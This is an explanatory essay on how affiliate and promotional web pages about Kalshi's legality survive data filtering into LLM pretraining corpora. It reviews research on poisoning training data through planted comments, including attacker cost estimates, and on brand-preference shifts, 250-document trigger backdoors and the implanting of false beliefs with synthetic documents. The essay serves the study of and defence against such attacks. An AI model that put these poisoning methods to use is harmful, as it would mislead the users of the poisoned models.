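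Some early efforts to find out which websites models learn from examined C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found white supremacist material, propaganda and conspiracy theories on sites in the dataset. Another early audit, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite, found that robots.txt restricted only 5 per cent of C4, but that the figure rose to 45 per cent when the auditors included sites' terms of service. Publishers therefore restricted much more content through their terms of service than through their instructions to crawlers.

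Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled a billion tokens from the September 2025 crawl and found that its topics largely matched those of the million most-visited websites, where shopping is the largest category at 18.6 per cent. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists blogspot.com, Wikipedia, WordPress and eBay among the most frequent domains in December 2025.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrects for errors in the software that detects AI text. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most central domains and 27.5 per cent on the least central, and it was higher on .com domains than on .gov or .edu. Some of this text is probably SEO material, because language models make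 templated pages even cheaper to produce. However, the researchers didn't sort pages by commercial purpose, and an AI-edited page can be accurate.

### An estimate for planted comments

A captured page still has to pass the developers' filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tracked pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated junk. Two Common Crawl archives contained 36 of these pages, but the researchers found only one in the 443 million FineWeb documents made from those archives.

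The most complete estimate of such losses concerns text that outsiders plant on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who posts comments promoting some claim, in the hope that a future model will learn it. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

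P(injectable) is the chance that a page has somewhere to put the comment. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found signs of a comment system on 3.4 per cent. This figure overstates the attacker's chances, because many sites require an account to comment. In the breakdown by platform, only about 23 per cent of the pages with comments had a form that anyone could use without an account. Counting only those pages would cut the final estimate from 0.13 to about 0.03 per cent, if comments on them survive at the same rate.

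P(captured) is the probability that planted text survives text extraction once a page has been crawled, not the probability that the page is crawled. The researchers took pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran a program that extracts the main text and discards menus and other clutter. The planted text survived 71.9 per cent of the time.

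P(not filtered) is 5.5 per cent, the product of the pass rates at three steps in the pipeline for Dolma 3, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8 per cent of the pages, an English filter kept 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1 per cent of the remainder.

Out of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 have comments. The planted text survives extraction on about 2,440 of these, and about 134 end up in the corpus. To get 250 planted documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting makes feasible. Other developers' filters could change the figure considerably. The researchers trained small models to test separately whether the planted text would change a model's answers.

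The same analysis rules out programmatic ads, which ad networks auction while a page loads, as a source of training text. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running its scripts, so it saves the empty slot before any ad arrives. Graf and colleagues found more than a million ad units in Common Crawl's files but no text ads. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, which does run the scripts, about three quarters of the ad units appeared in frames that the browser seals off from the rest of the page. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The researchers excluded affiliate links and sponsored articles because the site's owner controls those. Their finding therefore doesn't apply to promo-code pages, which carry the sales message in the article itself.

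Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. To test how this affects planted text, the researchers took 300 documents that had passed the filters, each with a planted claim that one company or product is better than another, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them paragraph by paragraph. The claim survived in 65.3 per cent of them. Strings of random characters, which another kind of attack relies on, survived in only 1.2 per cent. Rewriting removes odd-looking text but keeps most claims written in ordinary sentences, so a claim like "Kalshi is legal in all 50 states" would probably survive. The test didn't check whether caveats survive as often as claims do.

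### A page the marketer owns

Graf and colleagues didn't estimate how likely a marketer's own page is to get into training data. Everything in the right-hand column below is inference, with their factors as a starting point.

| Step | Planted comment (measured) | Marketer's own page (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the text onto a page | 3.4% | 100% |
| Getting the page crawled | Not part of the estimate | Depends on links, discovery and blocking |
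| Surviving text extraction | 71.9% | Probably higher for the main article; zero for text that a script loads |
| Passing rule-based filters | 28.8% | Unknown |
| Passing the English filter | 40.4% | Nearly 100% for a page in English |
| Passing the quality classifier | 47.1% | Unknown |

If the measured rates are used in place of the unknown ones, a crawled English page has a chance of 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.471, or about 10 per cent. That is more than seventy times the figure for a planted comment, but the comparison overstates the marketer's advantage, because a commenter who posts only on English pages with comment forms has the same 10 per cent chance. Owning the page does give the marketer more control, since the marketer writes all of it, no moderator can delete it, and it can stay up for years of monthly crawls. A commenter, however, can spread a claim over thousands of unrelated websites.

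The 10 per cent figure is also a poor guide for templated pages, which will tend to pass or fail the filters together because they are so similar. A publisher with fifty state pages in the crawl therefore can't count on about five reaching the corpus. Deduplication could also remove most of the fifty as near-copies, although it made no difference to the planted comments.

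## What data filters remove and what they keep

Developers discard most of what Common Crawl copies. This section uses an invented page to show how real filters would treat commercial content. Suppose an affiliate publishes a 900-word page called "Is Kalshi Legal in Maryland?" on a site about prediction markets. The page opens with the claim that Kalshi is legal in Maryland and every other state. It then explains in clean English how the contracts work and answers common questions under headings. A sign-up button carries the affiliate link, and a footer line discloses the commission. The affiliate has also made 49 near-copies for the other states.

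### Addresses and surface rules

The filter that needs the least computation checks only a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a ban on 4.6 million domains and a score that counts suspicious words in the address. The targets are adult sites, sites that could harm users, and sites with mostly spam or unstructured text. The developers avoided filtering adult content by the words on the page, partly because an earlier word list had removed too many legal and medical pages. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) banned about 13 million domains when they built *WanJuan-CC*, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl.

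The invented page would pass the filters unless a blocklist covered betting sites. Even then, a promo-code page on a national sports broadcaster's domain would probably pass, because blocking the domain would also remove the broadcaster's journalism.

Many pipelines apply text rules next. The Gopher rules, named after a 2021 DeepMind language model, are a common starting point. They require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and at least two common words such as "the" and "of". They reject a page if more than 30 per cent of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent four-word phrase makes up more than 16 per cent of its characters. The invented page passes all of these rules easily. To break the last one, the publisher would have to repeat "Kalshi legal in Maryland" about 35 times in 900 words.

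The rules remove a lot of commercial text, but mostly from shops. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, paired each with a random page from the same site, and ran ten filters over them. The Gopher rules removed 47 per cent of pages from women's fashion sites and 40 per cent from online stores, but only 19 per cent from sites about law and 20 per cent from sites about insurance or finance, among the lowest rates of any topic. Heavily filtered sites often had pages of product names and specifications, with little prose. Affiliate pages that discuss the law in full sentences are more like the law sites.

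Some developers have since loosened these rules because they remove too much technical text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, built a two-trillion-token English corpus from twelve years of Common Crawl. The original rules would have kept about a third of the documents at this stage, and their looser version kept 87 per cent. They loosened the rules to keep pages full of equations and code, and they acknowledge that this also lets more poor pages through. Their rule stage also includes a small classifier for templated content, which mostly removed advertising. That classifier is more likely to remove the invented page than any of the word-count rules are.

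### Fifty near-copies

Exact deduplication removes pages with identical text, so the publisher escapes it by changing the name of the state. Fuzzy deduplication looks for pages that overlap heavily. It breaks each page into short word sequences and measures how many two pages share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of sequences in the two pages. J is 1 if the sets are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so developers use a faster method called MinHash. A hash function turns each sequence into a number, and the software keeps the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability J. Jin and colleagues used five-word sequences and 128 hash functions, so they could estimate J as the share of the 128 functions for which the two pages' smallest numbers match.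 The software then treats two pages as duplicates if this estimate is above a threshold.

A 900-word page has 896 five-word sequences. If the word "Maryland" appears 25 times, well spaced out, changing it to "Ohio" alters 125 of those sequences. The two pages then share 771 of 1,021 distinct sequences, which gives a Jaccard similarity (J) of about 0.76. If the publisher also writes 150 words specific to each state, J falls to about 0.56. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the first pair as near-duplicates but not the second.

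Li and colleagues found many pages of this kind that had escaped fuzzy deduplication, including tax-rate pages for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for each state. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst cluster 99.96 per cent were duplicates. To remove them, they used semantic deduplication, in which a model turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and software compares the embeddings. The software gives a page points for each close match, from 2 at a similarity of 0.90 to 8 at 0.99 or above, and removes the page once it has 10.

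Suppose the fifty state pages all have a pairwise similarity of 0.985, which is worth 7 points per match. If the software processes them one at a time, the first page adds 7 points to each of the others, and the second adds another 7 to each of the remaining 48. The software then removes those 48, which have 14 points each. The two pages that survive both contain the claim that Kalshi is legal in every state.

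Which two pages remain depends on the order of processing, not on accuracy. This is a problem for legal text, where the detail that differs between two similar pages may be the answer. If the publisher had corrected only the Maryland page after the Fourth Circuit ruling, it could still resemble the other 49 closely enough for the software to delete it. Li and colleagues introduced the points system because deleting after a single match removed too many distinct pages. Even with this system, they report a false positive rate of 28 per cent in the highest similarity band. Jin and colleagues' fuzzy deduplication helps here by favouring copies from the most recent crawls, which are more likely to reflect the latest rulings.

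Repetition accounts for most of what CuraWeb discarded:

| Stage in CuraWeb | Documents left | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the crawl | 184.9 billion | |
| Exact deduplication | 41.4 billion | 22% |
| Address blocklist | 39.1 billion | 95% |
| Text rules | 34.2 billion | 87% |
| Learned quality filter | 23.3 billion | 68% |
| Fuzzy deduplication | 8.0 billion | 34% |
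| Semantic deduplication | 6.4 billion | 81% |

### Two measures of quality

Learned classifiers give each page a score, and two of them have become standard in open research. DCLM-fasttext measures how closely a page resembles a reference set. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, describe that set as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The classifier represents every word and every pair of neighbouring words as a vector, takes the average, and computes

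p = σ(w · v + b)

where v is the average vector, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A classifier like this can pick up tone and vocabulary, but it has very little information about what the page asserts. If the publisher changed "Kalshi is legal in Maryland" to "Kalshi is not legal in Maryland", a handful of the page's roughly 1,800 words and word pairs would change, and the score would hardly move.

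FineWeb-Edu scores web pages on how useful they are for teaching. Its developers had a large model, Llama 3 70B, rate sample pages, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that legal analysis can get a low score because it isn't laid out like a lesson, and that a page with a heavy commercial slant or outdated information can get a high one.

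To find out what the two filters do to a corpus, Wettig and colleagues sorted about 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. They then used each filter to select the 30 billion tokens it scored highest.

| Category | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format: product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Format: listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
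| Format: spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Format: user review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Format: frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Format: knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Format: news article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Topic: finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Topic: crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Topic: sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

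Both filters remove undisguised selling at a higher rate than text overall. Each keeps about 15 per cent of the text, so the shares can be converted into a survival rate for each format. About 4 per cent of product-page text survives DCLM-fasttext, compared with 15 per cent of listicle text and roughly a third of question-and-answer text. The same sales message might therefore be several times as likely to survive if the publisher lays it out as answers to common questions, as many affiliates already do. This assumes that an affiliate's page scores like other pages in its format, which Wettig and colleagues didn't test.

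News articles also lose share, and DCLM-fasttext cuts their share by more than half. They are the pages most likely to report a recent court ruling against Kalshi. Product pages lose even more, so news grows relative to them, but it shrinks relative to listicles, which keep their share.

The filters differ in how much they depend on subject and format. When Wettig and colleagues picked documents at random to match FineWeb-Edu's mix of topics and formats, the resulting model achieved 84 per cent of the filter's average gain on benchmarks. For DCLM-fasttext the figure was only 35 per cent, so that filter must rely more on differences between individual pages. Lucy and colleagues had earlier found that several older classifiers behaved like topic filters. One older method scores text by how predictable it is to a model trained on Wikipedia. A developer who kept only the top tenth of pages by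 that score would keep 24 per cent of the pages from law sites.

The invented page probably has a fair chance of passing the DCLM-fasttext filter because of its question headings and explanatory tone. It probably has a lower chance of passing the FineWeb-Edu filter.

### Good form and bad law

Newer filters use more than one score, but the scores still mostly measure how well a page is written. CuraWeb's quality filter rates each page from 0 to 3 on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and rejects it if any score falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues report that most rejections were for garbled text, broken sentences or clutter, rather than for factual correctness or the quality of opinions. Their scheme also scores logic, penalising unsupported claims, but this filter doesn't use that score.

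A fluent web page can be hateful, just as it can be wrong about the law. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), an earlier study, divided web pages into three groups by the Wikipedia-based predictability score. One detector flagged hate speech on 5.8 per cent of the "high quality" pages and 5.7 per cent of the "low quality" ones.

A later step in CuraWeb scores each page on knowledge, educational value, practical help and reasoning, and drops pages that total 1 or less out of 12. Pages dominated by promotion get 0 for educational value. But a page with one point for basic facts and one for practical advice still passes this step, and the invented page would likely get both.

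A commercial page about a legal question could also benefit from its topic. Law and government is one of the three largest categories in the finished corpus, and the last sampling step gives legal pages more weight and shopping pages less. Graf and colleagues report that the filtering pipeline for the open corpus Dolma 3 uses a quality threshold that varies with the subject. A page about the legality of a betting product could count as law, finance, sport or shopping, and would be treated differently under each label.

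If CuraWeb removes the page, the safety score is the most likely reason. The scoring guide gives 0 to pages involving gambling. Courts haven't settled whether Kalshi's sports contracts are gambling, but the classifier's score in effect settles the question for the corpus. If the classifier treats the contracts as gambling, it may also reject careful articles about the litigation.

Recent commercial practice is consistent with the research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes how deduplication, text rules and a classifier cut the company's English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. Reflection first tested the two standard classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, on a small set of deliberately difficult pages that its staff had labelled good or bad. A score of 0.5 means a classifier is no better than chance at ranking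 a good page above a bad one. FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52, DCLM-fasttext 0.65 and Reflection's own classifier 0.91.

The better classifier may well catch more thin affiliate pages, but it still rates pages on quality. The report's initial signals include page length, repeated phrases, blocked words and the domain's category on a public blocklist, but nothing on affiliate links or factual accuracy. Reflection also repeats its highest-rated web text up to about twice in training, so the model may train twice on a polished page that gets through.

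### Filters aimed at selling

Search researchers were filtering spam well before it was necessary for language models. In *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets*, Cormack, Smucker and Clarke (2010) scored a billion web pages for spam on an ordinary computer in 48 hours and improved the results of nearly every search system they tested. But they defined spam as pages designed to deceive search engines, so an affiliate page that answers the query in its title may not count as spam.

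Several developers have since trained classifiers to recognise advertising in training data. *PanGu-α* (2021), on a Chinese language model, describes a keyword filter for advertisements followed by a spam classifier trained on 10,000 junk documents picked out by hand. *Yuan 1.0* (2021), on another Chinese model, describes a classifier used to remove about two terabytes of text, half of it labelled as advertising. Reviewers checked samples of the supposed advertisements and found few high-quality documents, and the developers discarded everything with that label.

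Promotional text often gets past general filters. Jin and colleagues added an advertisement classifier after noticing how much of it had survived their rules, deduplication and safety checks. *Fanar* (2025), on an Arabic-centred AI platform, likewise reports that advertisements and SEO content passed the first two filtering stages. An educational classifier in the style of FineWeb-Edu gave some of the remaining advertisements low scores, so a general quality filter can catch some of them.

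None of this shows that removing advertising makes a model more accurate about the law. Small models that Jin and colleagues trained on their own corpus did better on general tests than those they trained on RefinedWeb, but the two corpora differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the advertisement classifier. All these classifiers detect the language of advertising. They would probably flag a paragraph about a sign-up bonus, but most of the invented page reads like an explanation.

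Idahl and colleagues come closest to measuring commercial motive. Their models label each document on 18 properties, including commercial bias, which is how much commercial influence affects a page's objectivity. Commercial bias has five levels, so a developer can remove only the worst pages, or require low bias together with strong reasoning. Another property, how quickly a page's content goes out of date, would be just as useful for legal questions. The researchers have released labels for more than three billion documents.

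The models are fast enough to label a large web dataset. The largest of the three takes about 10 hours on one modern graphics processor to label a million documents. At that rate, labelling the 6.4 billion documents left in CuraWeb after deduplication would take about 66,000 processor-hours, or less than a day on a cluster of 4,000 processors. The quality of the labels is still uncertain. They were tested against the answers of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the results show how closely the small models match the large one, but not whether either would identify a commission-driven answer to a legal question.

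### Affiliate links and the order of the steps

A link that pays the publisher is much better evidence of commercial motive than tone. Some affiliate links are easy to recognise because affiliate networks use fixed URL patterns. An Amazon affiliate link, for example, contains the word "tag" followed by the affiliate's identifier. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018) listed such patterns for many companies and used them to find affiliate links on YouTube and Pinterest.

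Publishers can hide the pattern behind a shortened address or a redirect through their own domain. *Turning Trust to Transactions* (2026), a study of YouTube, therefore follows each link and records the redirects that lead to the shop. Even so, 71 per cent of the links had no label after the first phase of the analysis. This approach also needs a working link. A crawl from 2021 contains the address on the page, but the redirect behind it may no longer work. Both detectors were built to study whether influencers disclose their commissions, so using them to clean training data would be new.

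The usual order of processing makes a commercial motive harder to detect. CuraWeb's developers extract the main text first, using a program that removes headers, footers and advertisements. On the invented page, this removes the disclosure, which is in the footer. The words on the sign-up button might survive, but the link address is lost in plain text. When a classifier scores the page, the claim about Maryland is intact but the two clearest signs that the publisher earns a commission are gone, so the cleaned page looks more neutral than the one a human visitor would see.

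A developer could fix this by checking the original page for known affiliate link patterns and disclosure phrases before extracting the text, then attaching the result to the text as a label for later filters. Common Crawl archives the page code, including links, which is how Bevendorff and colleagues could count pages with Amazon affiliate links. The check would miss disguised links, and it would flag otherwise ordinary newspaper articles that contain a single affiliate link. The number and position of the links might help separate those cases, though Bevendorff and colleagues' surface measures could not reliably distinguish honest reviews from imitations.

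### Scoring the source or checking the claim

A provenance score would rate a page by where it comes from, so that a court's website outranks a promo-code site. Existing pipelines use provenance mainly to exclude pages, through blocklists. Some older classifiers come closer to a provenance score. Lucy and colleagues describe one, used for Meta's first LLaMA model, that was trained on pages cited on Wikipedia. But it scores a new page by how much it reads like those sources, not by whether Wikipedia cites it. It favoured news sites, so a commercial page written like a news report could also score well. Developers can also keep such pages and label their source, so that the model can learn to give them less weight.

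Claim checking would deal with the problem most directly, but none of the pipelines described here does it. A checker could use the CFTC's own records to test a statement that the agency approved a contract. "Kalshi is legal in Maryland" is harder to check because the question has no final answer. The checker would have to judge whether the publisher's confidence was justified on the day it wrote the page, which requires the page's date and a record of the rulings up to then. It would also have to check whether the law had changed since. This is more demanding than labelling tone, though a developer could limit it to the small part of a corpus that deals with legal and financial questions.

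### Law firms also write to win customers

The main objection to filtering by motive is that many useful explanations of the law are marketing. A law firm publishes a page on how long an injured person has to sue in Maryland to attract clients. The page may still be correct, clear and free, and the reader may not find a better one. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) makes the general point that commercial content doesn't necessarily introduce falsehoods. Web crawls also contain few pages about law, so a broad filter could leave little behind. If a crawl has 100 pages on a narrow question, with 60 from law firms, 30 from affiliates and 10 from courts or the press, removing every commercial page leaves 10.

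One reply is that the form of payment matters. An affiliate who earns a commission on each sign-up loses money when a reader decides to wait. A law firm usually earns nothing by giving a flat yes, and it has a professional reputation to protect. It may be biased towards making matters sound complicated enough to need a lawyer, but that bias is less likely to make an open question look settled. A filter that removed only pages that earn sign-up commissions would leave 70 of the 100 pages in the example.

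Even this narrower filter would remove some good text. For example, it would remove DeFi Rate's page, which clearly distinguishes what an exchange accepts from what the law permits. A filter that combined Idahl and colleagues' labels for commercial bias and reasoning might keep a page like that while removing commercial pages with little reasoning.

Sampling the text a filter removes, as *Yuan 1.0* did, would show how much useful material is being lost. *Yuan 1.0* found little worth saving, but its sample was Chinese web text on all subjects, and the result may not hold for legal pages in English. A developer could have lawyers read a few hundred of the rejected legal pages before deleting the rest. The objection that filtering loses useful material is strong against a filter for everything commercial, and much weaker against one that targets commission-paid pages and has passed a check like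 this.

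## How repeated claims become a model's answers

After filtering, a pretraining corpus might contain hundreds of promotional pages about Kalshi and a few dozen that mention the lawsuits. What a model learns from these pages depends mainly on how often each claim appears, but also on whether the wrong claims are consistent with each other and whether the model can distinguish the sources. Post-training can then weaken what the model learned, or only keep it from appearing in the model's answers.

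### A corpus of 1,000 pages

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 pages about whether Kalshi's sports contracts are legal. On 950 pages the key sentence ends with "legal everywhere", and on the other 50 it ends with "disputed". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each ending is a single token and that the earlier text on a page doesn't help predict which ending follows.

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives "legal everywhere" a probability of q and "disputed" the remaining 1 − q, its average penalty over the 1,000 pages is

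L(q) = −0.95 ln q − 0.05 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest at q = 0.95, where it is about 0.20. A model that split its probability evenly would have a penalty of 0.69. One that gave "legal everywhere" 99 per cent would have a penalty of 0.24, because it would be penalised heavily on the 50 pages that end the other way. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, so q moves towards 0.95, the share of pages that end with "legal everywhere".

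The formula does not depend on the law. If the Supreme Court ruled for the states and nobody rewrote the pages, q would still be 0.95. The formula also counts each copied page in full, as if it were an independent opinion, and gives a page from January the same weight as one from November.

If the chatbot always picks the most likely token, a 95 per cent probability of "legal everywhere" means that every user reads that answer. If it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, about one user in twenty reads "disputed".

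In a real corpus, deduplication could remove 900 of the 950 pages as near-copies, which would bring q down to 0.5. The text before the key sentence also usually gives some clue to how it ends. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pages are news reports, of which 40 end with "disputed" and 10 with "legal everywhere". The best prediction then gives "disputed" a probability of 80 per cent after an opening that reads like a news report, and "legal everywhere" a probability of 99 per cent after any other opening (940 of 950 pages). The model would answer differently depending on whether the user's question resembled a headline or a search query, so it would have no single belief about Kalshi.

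### Scattered errors and one shared rule

Repetition might do less harm if the wrong claims contradicted each other. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including factoring and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In the other, all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule, so the wrong solutions were as systematic as the right ones.

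The obvious test is whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. But this test is misleading when an error can take many forms. A model that merely copies frequencies gives the correct solution 50 per cent and divides the other 50 per cent among the possible errors. With ten possible errors, the correct solution beats each of them by 50 to 5, though the model has no preference for the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

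share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that copies frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, however many errors are possible.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models modestly preferred correct solutions to random errors. The low scores of the smaller ones don't mean that they preferred errors, because very small models also assign probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. No model preferred correct solutions to those that followed the single false rule. Scores in this comparison fell slightly below 50 per cent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov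 compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7 and 49.3 per cent. The contrast between random and systematic errors also held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters.

When most solutions followed the false rule, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions were false, and in 90 per cent when 80 per cent were false. A similar test with Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result for consistent errors. Krestnikov changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in half of the text, and the models showed no preference for the original paragraphs.

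The claim "legal in all 50 states" resembles the single false rule because it gives the same answer for every state. If affiliates made independent mistakes, with one wrong about Ohio and another about Utah, a model might learn to favour the correct answers. But affiliates use templates and copy competitors, so they repeat the same mistakes. One error repeated across fifty pages could therefore do more damage than a different error on each page.

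This is a loose analogy. The experiments used synthetic mathematics, in which a model can in principle work out the right answer, but a model can't work out how a court will rule from a promotional page. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Consistency also can't be the whole explanation, because one false rule of a different kind, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, lost to the truth by 55.6 per cent to 44.4.

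Krestnikov originally attributed the results to compression, arguing that a model can store a rule in less space than a list of unrelated errors, so it should resist errors more strongly the more information they take to describe. Two experiments designed to show this turned out to measure something else, and Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim. Compression remains a possible explanation, but nobody has shown that it accounts for these results.

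### Brand preferences before and after instruction tuning

Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus and also tested how such text affects a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained short passages favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers then gave the models 20 new prompts for each pair of companies and measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

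They repeated the test after instruction tuning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from example conversations. These conversations covered general chat and safety, and contained none of the planted text. The table gives the shift towards the promoted company, in percentage points, compared with a model of the same size trained without the planted text.

| Planted share of tokens | 65M model, before tuning | 65M model, after tuning | 1.3B model, before tuning | 1.3B model, after tuning |
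|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

In the 1.3B model, a hundred times as much planted text produced less than twice the shift. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift at every amount tested. The remaining 2.3 to 3.3 points could be partly noise, since there were only 20 prompts per pair.

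The format of the planted text made some difference. The figures in the table come from passages written as a conversation between a user and an assistant. At the highest dose, passages marked "Q:" and "A:" shifted the tuned 1.3B model by 2.2 points, while similar text without labels did not shift it. Affiliates often write in questions and answers, but a gap this small is weak evidence that the format helps them.

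The smallest dose, 0.001 per cent, would be 20 million tokens of CuraWeb's two trillion, or about 17,000 pages as long as the invented Kalshi page. Few affiliate campaigns on a single legal question are likely to get that many pages past the filters. But a campaign about Kalshi and Maryland might need fewer pages, because the web has much less text about them than about Boeing and Airbus, the subjects of the planted passages.

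At the highest dose, post-training left 40 per cent of the shift in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. This doesn't establish that post-training would remove almost all of the shift in a larger commercial model. The decline with size wasn't steady, since less of the shift remained in the 709M model than in the 1.3B model. Each model was also trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same percentage of planted text, the largest was trained on twenty times as much of it as the smallest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of exposure.

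Tuning on example conversations may teach a model to compare companies even-handedly without removing the underlying association. The model would then score lower on this test, but a different prompt might bring the preference back. Learning to make balanced comparisons also wouldn't necessarily help the model answer "Is Kalshi legal in Maryland?", because the user is asking for a fact that the example conversations probably never mention.

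### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Discussions of poisoned training data often cite a figure of 250 documents, much smaller than 17,000. Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* that this many were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its training set. Graf and colleagues took their target of 250 planted documents from this result.

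A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. For example, an attacker might teach a model to produce nonsense whenever the prompt contains a rare string of characters. Ordinary text almost never contains that string, so nearly all the training examples of it come from the attacker. If the string occurs on 250 pages and nonsense follows it every time, the best prediction after the string is nonsense, even in a corpus of billions of pages.

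A claim about Kalshi competes with every other page on the subject. Suppose a campaigner adds 250 "disputed" pages to the corpus of 1,000, which already contains 50. "Disputed" pages then make up 300 of 1,250, or 24 per cent, and a chatbot that picks the most likely answer still replies "legal everywhere". On a question that few people have written about, 250 pages could be decisive. If the corpus held only 20 other pages on Maryland, the campaigner's 250 would make up 93 per cent of the pages on that topic. Their effect would come from that share, so 250 would not be a special threshold.

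### False facts implanted through documents

The best evidence on how models come to believe factual claims comes from researchers who deliberately implant false ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook chapters, set in a world where a false claim is true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, on the mixture. They repeated this for 24 false claims, one at a time. Writing the documents for one claim cost between $16 and $80.

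The researchers measured what they call belief depth to find out whether the model had absorbed the claim or was only repeating it. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, kept asserting it when challenged, and represented it internally in the same way as things it had learned normally.

The documents for one financial claim described invented research showing that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers then asked the model to fix an underperforming trading program, it proposed building the theory into the code. Another model learned that cakes bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. It could reason at length before answering, and in one case it mentioned the usual advice of 350°F but rejected it.

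Most of the implanted claims also persisted when challenged directly. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles lowered its belief only slightly, as did four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. Claims that conflicted with basic science, such as a false law of gravity, were much easier to undo. False claims were easier to implant when the model had originally assigned them a higher probability.

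For comparison, the researchers also put false claims in the model's instructions without any training. The model used the claims in its work but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to train a model to absorb facts from its prompt more deeply. Even after this training, the model abandoned those beliefs under push-back more easily than beliefs trained from documents.

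In side experiments, Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with each other. It mattered little whether they looked realistic or whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A promo-code page states its claims directly and agrees with its competitors' pages, and its low standing as a legal source might not weaken its effect on a model.

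The researchers also compared varied documents with paraphrases of a single text. The paraphrases were just as good at teaching the model to repeat the claim when asked about it directly, but much worse at getting it to use the claim elsewhere. Templated pages are close to paraphrases, so they might teach a chatbot to answer that Kalshi is legal in all 50 states without affecting the list of legal risks it draws up for someone in Baltimore. A claim that also appears in news stories, forum posts and product reviews would probably affect such indirect answers too.

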